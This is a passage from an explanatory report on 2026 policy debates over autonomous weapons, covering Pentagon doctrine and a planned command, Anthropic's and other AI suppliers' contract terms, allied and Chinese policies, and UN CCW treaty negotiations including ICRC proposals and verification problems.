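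A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, which the directive does not require and which is expected to change, according to the doctrine. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical.

The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, cautions them against relying too much on AI output, and adds material on reducing civilian harm. Weeks earlier, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base, which killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts hope that more automation would prevent such mistakes. For example, software could compare each proposed target with Google Maps and alert a person to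 anything odd. Like Arkin's governor, this check would use a map to protect buildings, but a person would decide how to respond to the warning.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planning team, Project Agincourt, wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

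National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not pass it.

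The command could affect how strictly the Pentagon tests its weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. Competition organisers can easily count the targets a drone destroys, but they can reward it for correctly holding fire only if they have included people it must not attack.

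A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with authority to run operational tests. It would be responsible for fielding drones quickly and could also help judge whether they were ready. The directive's senior review would still apply unless the revision changes it.

### Anthropic's two limits

AI suppliers can also restrict how an army uses their products. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, refused to drop its bans on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

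Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models' reliability. The WARBENCH results are consistent with his view. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released earlier in February, came first in that test but broke 8 percent of the legal constraints.

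The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company dictating how it made operational decisions. The June memorandum later addressed a similar concern by requiring that no company be able to block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to modify it without the government's approval.

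The Pentagon's concern is partly reasonable, because voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but not the head of a software company, and a supplier that turned off a system during a battle could get soldiers killed. But a contract can forbid a use without letting the supplier turn the system off. A contract that allows "any lawful use" also does little to limit autonomous weapons, because American law does not generally prohibit them and the administration can rewrite the directive.

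On 27 February Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The label can exclude a company from defence work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. In June Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran.

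The June memorandum extends the dispute to other companies. It requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

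Human Rights Watch also wrote that Hegseth's January order had "apparently removed" the Pentagon's requirement for human judgement over force. That seems mistaken, since Bloomberg reported in June that the requirement still applied.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon soon after the talks with Anthropic failed. It accepted all lawful uses, but the contract terms it published bar the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, so this restriction may rule out very little, even though it sounds close to Anthropic's limit.

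OpenAI argued that it had other protections. The contract cites the January 2023 version of the directive, and the company said those standards would still bind the use of its models even if the Pentagon later weakened its policy. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon could not install them on a drone. This restriction would prevent some uses, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a drone with a working data link.

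Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted all lawful uses on classified systems. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly stated its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave the company no right to veto lawful military decisions. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would apply even when the government considered the use lawful, whereas OpenAI and Google largely left the decision to the law and Pentagon policy.

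### Britain, NATO and China

Other governments use similar phrases. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several of them. JSP 936, a British defence ministry directive from 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

Britain's wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The defence ministry does not think this always requires a person to supervise the weapon in real time. For example, it says that defending a ship against hypersonic missiles may require a weapon that fires faster than anyone could react, in which case control can come from limits people set beforehand. Britain uses the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" but, like the United States, does not require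 a person to approve every target.

JSP 936 is more specific about procedure. It requires project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and makes senior officers responsible for ensuring they do. The teams still have to decide how the ministry's general principles apply to a particular weapon.

China's public policy consists mainly of diplomatic papers. A 2021 position paper says that weapons should remain under human control, that people should be able to suspend them at any time, and that humans must bear ultimate responsibility. The paper addresses stopping a weapon more clearly than the American directive does, but its recommendations are for countries in general and are not orders to Chinese forces.

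A 2022 Chinese paper also describes the autonomous weapons China considers unacceptable. They would be lethal, operate without any human control, kill indiscriminately, be impossible to stop, and develop through their own learning beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a drone that chose its own human targets but had a working stop command would not fit the description.

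### One checklist for all of them

This comparison covers what each policy requires for a machine's ethical judgement. Its entries for the April doctrine rely on Bloomberg's account because the Pentagon has not published the document.

| Policy | Specifying the judgement | Testing it | Updating it after deployment | Overriding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Orders testable requirements but contains none | Realistic weapon tests, with no ethical pass mark | Monitoring and retesting after relevant changes | Operators can deactivate functions; no rule on overriding a refusal to fire |
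| June memorandum | No ethical standard beyond law and policy | Orders standard test methods | Yearly reviews of policy | Ability to take corrective action; suppliers must not be able to disable systems |
| April doctrine | Calls for guidelines but supplies none | No method reported | No rule reported | Commanders remain responsible |
| British policy | General principles for teams to apply | Ethical risk assessments and tests, with no common pass mark | Risk management throughout the system's life | Human involvement suited to the context |
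| China's papers | General appeal to shared human values | Safety assessments, with no method | Human involvement throughout the weapon's life | People can suspend the weapon at any time |

The directive is especially unclear about overrides. It requires controls that let operators "activate and deactivate system functions". An ethical governor would presumably be one of those functions, so an operator might be able to switch it off and keep firing. Arkin's design requires two people to override the governor and notifies military lawyers. The directive has no comparable rule, even though disabling a restraint is very different from stopping an attack.

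Its rules on updates are stronger, but hard to follow in a fast-moving war. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly, and testers must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features. An army that updated a drone's software every week could not repeat thousands of field trials each time, so it would have to rely mostly on simulations or decide which changes were too small to matter.

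In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the projects included software that identifies targets. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, but four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

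Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The guidelines are in a memo, which has less authority than a directive. Several officials wanted more help from people who understood the guidelines. The office that helps teach them was allowed in 2023 to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

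## What would an international agreement require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have been discussing one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up "elements" of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

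In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements a week later. They define autonomous weapons, list prohibitions that follow from the law of war, and require control and human judgement. They also include measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and to keep people accountable.

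### What the definition covers

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record, shortly before the group adopted its report, that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function.

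The group's definition could cover the Altius drone even when an operator makes the final decision on each target, because the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, classifies some weapons partly by how people intend to use them. Under the group's definition, an army could not avoid the rules by promising to keep an operator involved, but the rules would also apply to some weapons that always have an operator.

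A weapon falls outside the definition if it attacks only a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have chosen the group themselves, for instance a particular formation. If they give the weapon a class of targets, such as all tanks of one model, and it finds individual tanks itself, it counts as autonomous. This distinction is close to the Pentagon's, and it is equally unclear how it applies to a formation that scatters before the weapon arrives.

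### Limits on weapons and duties on people

The group's draft of July 2026 prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says this rule puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The final report also restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Neither rule bans a weapon that can be used lawfully.

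The table sorts the main requirements that states discussed in the group's last months. Some are technical limits on the weapon, and others are duties on people. Several changed or disappeared before the group adopted its report.

| Requirement | Applies mainly to |
|---|---|
| Users can anticipate and limit the effects | The weapon and its users |
| Users can limit the types of target, the area and the duration | The weapon, with settings that people choose |
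| Only a person can change the target and mission parameters | The weapon |
| People can deactivate the weapon | The weapon |
| Testing in realistic and varied conditions | Developers and armed forces |
| Legal review of new weapons | States |
| Control and human judgement | Commanders and operators |
| Responsibility for violations | States and individuals |

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week, the ICRC's delegate pointed out that the draft's technical limits gave no figures for maximum area or time. An army could therefore confine a weapon to one field for ten minutes or let it operate along a whole front for a week, as long as the army judged the attack lawful.

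Delegates also disagreed about whether these measures should be compulsory. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC also opposed making them optional and said that every autonomous weapon needed all the measures, though the details could vary. Canada wanted options because it thought the right measures depended on the circumstances.

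Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. France listed four subjects that still needed work: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, the technical details of testing, and how to apply accountability in practice. The group agreed on a structure for a treaty but left out much of what an engineer would need to build a weapon that complied with it.

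### Control by whom?

In March the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as ThePrint reported. During the final week, in den Bosch proposed "control and human judgment" instead. The new order matters because "human" no longer clearly describes "control".

Israel welcomed the change, saying the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Britain argued that human control is only one of the controls a weapon may need. Greece accepted the new wording because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had recommended attaching "human" to both words. According to Italy's delegate, the final report lets people exercise control directly or indirectly, so an officer who sets a weapon's area and time limit before launch may count as exercising control.

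Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation, citing air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The ICRC held that existing law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, but it did not insist on direct control of the weapon. A gunner, for example, cannot recall a shell but can know roughly where it will land and what is there.

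According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected in 2025 that "human judgment and control" was a new term and not a legal requirement. In September 2026, the United States praised the group's explanation of the two concepts, which ties them to compliance with the law of war. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. States therefore agreed to the phrase without agreeing that it imposes new obligations.

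### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale. The July draft already covered unpredictable weapons, so in August the ICRC proposed adding two rules. One would ban any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

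The second rule excludes objects that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian service. A weapon launched while the bus is carrying troops may reach it when it is full of civilians. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object before the weapon reaches it.

A limit on duration can greatly reduce the risk to civilians. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that at least one enters while the weapon is searching is about 10 percent if the search lasts one hour and about 91 percent if it lasts 24 hours. The ICRC and several states also wanted to restore the draft's reference to the number of engagements, which the group had removed. Limiting a weapon to two strikes would not prevent mistakes, but it would cap the number of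 mistaken strikes at two.

These rules avoid most of the need to encode ethics. The weapon would not have to judge whether a man with a phone is directing mortar fire, whether a wounded soldier can still fight, or whether someone deserves mercy, because it could not target people. Its software would need to recognise certain military objects and stay within its limits. The person who activates the weapon would judge beforehand whether an attack at that place and time is likely to be proportionate.

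Some hard cases would remain. A tank crew may try to surrender, or a child may walk up to a radar. A designer might try to evade the ban by programming a weapon to look for rifles, which are military objects but usually have someone holding them. The ICRC's wording would probably cover this, since a profile that finds people by their rifles still represents people.

The ban would also rule out a weapon that spared civilians better than soldiers do, if Arkin's hopes for such machines came true. The ICRC answers that it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. That prediction could be wrong. But the ban would be easier to apply than a rule allowing such weapons when they outperformed soldiers, because states have no agreed way to measure whether they do.

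### Would existing law be enough?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, the law of war already applies fully, human control helps ensure compliance, and each state should choose the form of that control. It also said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of using force. Like Arkin's argument, this implies that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths if the weapons prove more precise than soldiers.

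India asked that new rules not hinder legitimate research or stigmatise the technology, and said that states face different security situations. South Korea warned against separate efforts that leave out major powers. A related worry is that rivals would ignore a treaty. In a June memorandum, President Trump accused America's rivals of caring little about human oversight of military AI.

In den Bosch told Reuters that supporters of new rules see a gap in existing law because that law puts duties on states and individuals, not on machines. Austria argued that without a treaty, countries would interpret the law in many ways. Switzerland wanted a binding agreement but was open to combining binding and political commitments, which might make it easier for hesitant states to join.

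Existing law is enough for clear cases. For example, an army may not release a weapon into a town if the weapon cannot tell a school from a barracks. The law gives less guidance when its meaning is disputed, as it has been between the ICRC and the United States over human control. The precision of some weapons is not an argument against every new rule, since a ban on unpredictable weapons would have little effect on precise ones.

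The concern about rivals is harder to answer. In 1997, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated a treaty outside the CCW, but Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. Still, most countries have kept to the ban, and the legal trade in these mines has almost stopped. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also have some effect without the major powers, though probably not on the battlefields where those powers use the weapons.

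### Two more years

Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, around 100 countries support binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

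In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" and says a binding agreement is still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to start treaty negotiations immediately. The experts can now go further than their previous task and work on an agreement itself, but they could spend two years producing one that isn't legally binding.

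The ICRC also pointed to an October vote in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member. In that vote, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The full Assembly votes separately, and its totals can differ. In 2024, a resolution on these weapons received 161 votes in the committee and 166 in the full Assembly. Such resolutions show political support but do not oblige anyone to negotiate or to stop using a weapon.

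Negotiations may be able to start without consensus. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference to consider a new protocol. By September, 70 parties, more than half, had declared support for negotiations. However, the conference would probably still seek consensus on the text, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it.

### Ethics and the public conscience

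Panama regretted that the experts' report left out ethical considerations. The summary by In den Bosch also mentions no ethical duty beyond the legal ones, so the elements do not appear to include a separate ethical obligation.

An agreement under the CCW would still have an ethical background, because the convention's preamble includes a version of the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed the original at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899. Under the clause, people remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers.

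Lawyers disagree about how much the clause adds. On a narrow reading, it means only that customary law still binds states where a treaty has a gap. On a broader reading, a weapon could be unlawful because it offends humanity or the public conscience, even if no specific rule forbids it. Public revulsion at machines that kill would then matter legally as well as morally.

There is no agreed way to measure the public conscience. The 2021 survey for Human Rights Watch and the votes at the United Nations are evidence of unease, but neither shows that the public rejects every autonomous weapon. The clause also has little effect when governments disclose little about their weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* raises this problem for China, saying that the country's lack of transparency makes it hard to tell whether existing law, including the "protective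 spirit" of the clause, can restrain China.

Moving ethics from the preamble into the binding rules would not necessarily help. A duty to "respect ethical principles" would be too vague for engineers to implement or inspectors to check. The Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people is more useful because it turns a moral objection into a rule about target profiles.

### Could anyone check the software?

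Türkiye insisted that the experts' report should not require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Other states that make these weapons would presumably object too. The French delegate listed "verification measures" among the report's contents, but In den Bosch's summary contains none. The phrase may be a translation of the French *contrôle*, which can mean either checking or control.

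Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone can become autonomous through a software update that leaves its appearance unchanged. Even with access to the code, inspectors might not be able to tell what it is for. A weapon trained to recognise people to avoid them may contain the same image classifier as one trained to target them, so inspectors would also have to find out what the rest of the program does when the classifier detects someone.

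A treaty could require each state to deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its approved software. This is a short code that a computer calculates from a program, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Investigators who recovered a drone could calculate the fingerprint of its program and compare it with the deposited one. A match would show that the drone carried the declared version, but not that this version was lawful. The method would also fail if the drone erased its memory or the army had a second program it never declared.

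Physical limits are easier to verify. An inspector can measure how long a battery lasts and estimate the area a drone could search. The United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. That could build some trust, but a government breaking the rules would have little reason to reveal it.

### When the weapon changes

States that have joined the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be lawful. It is less clear when a modified weapon needs another review, and France and the United States both said the expert group had not settled this. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also change after their first version.

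An update that corrects a battery display probably needs no new review, while one that adds a type of target clearly does. Changes that a weapon learns in the field are harder to classify. It might start treating delivery vans as armoured vehicles, even though nobody changed its instructions. An army could argue that this didn't break the proposed rule that only a person may change a weapon's targets, because the target was still "armoured vehicles" and only how the software identified them had changed.

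A treaty could ban weapons from learning after activation and require a new review whenever an update affects how they identify, select or engage targets. Armies would probably resist these rules because they would slow updates in a war where both sides change their software constantly.

### Police and armed groups

The CCW covers wars between states and civil wars, but not riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. A CCW protocol would therefore not directly govern a police force that used an autonomous weapon against a crowd or a suspect.

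This was partly why the experts argued over a phrase about which law applies. Panama and Bangladesh wanted a broad reference to international law, which would include human rights law where it applied. Canada and Israel preferred to refer to the law of war in armed conflict. The summary by In den Bosch describes human judgement as ensuring compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict", which does not cover ordinary policing.

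Human rights law usually allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC thinks autonomous weapons that target people would probably be incompatible with this rule. An officer may have to talk to someone, wait, or accept some danger, and a machine that fires when a person matches a profile does none of these things. States could extend the ban to police through a separate agreement or their own laws.

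The CCW's rules also bind armed groups in a civil war, but a group that already ignores the law of war is unlikely to follow a new protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that weapons targeting people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them. A ban could reduce how many of these weapons states make, lose or sell. It would do less to stop people assembling them from commercial drones, since the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was a consumer product and software is easy to copy.
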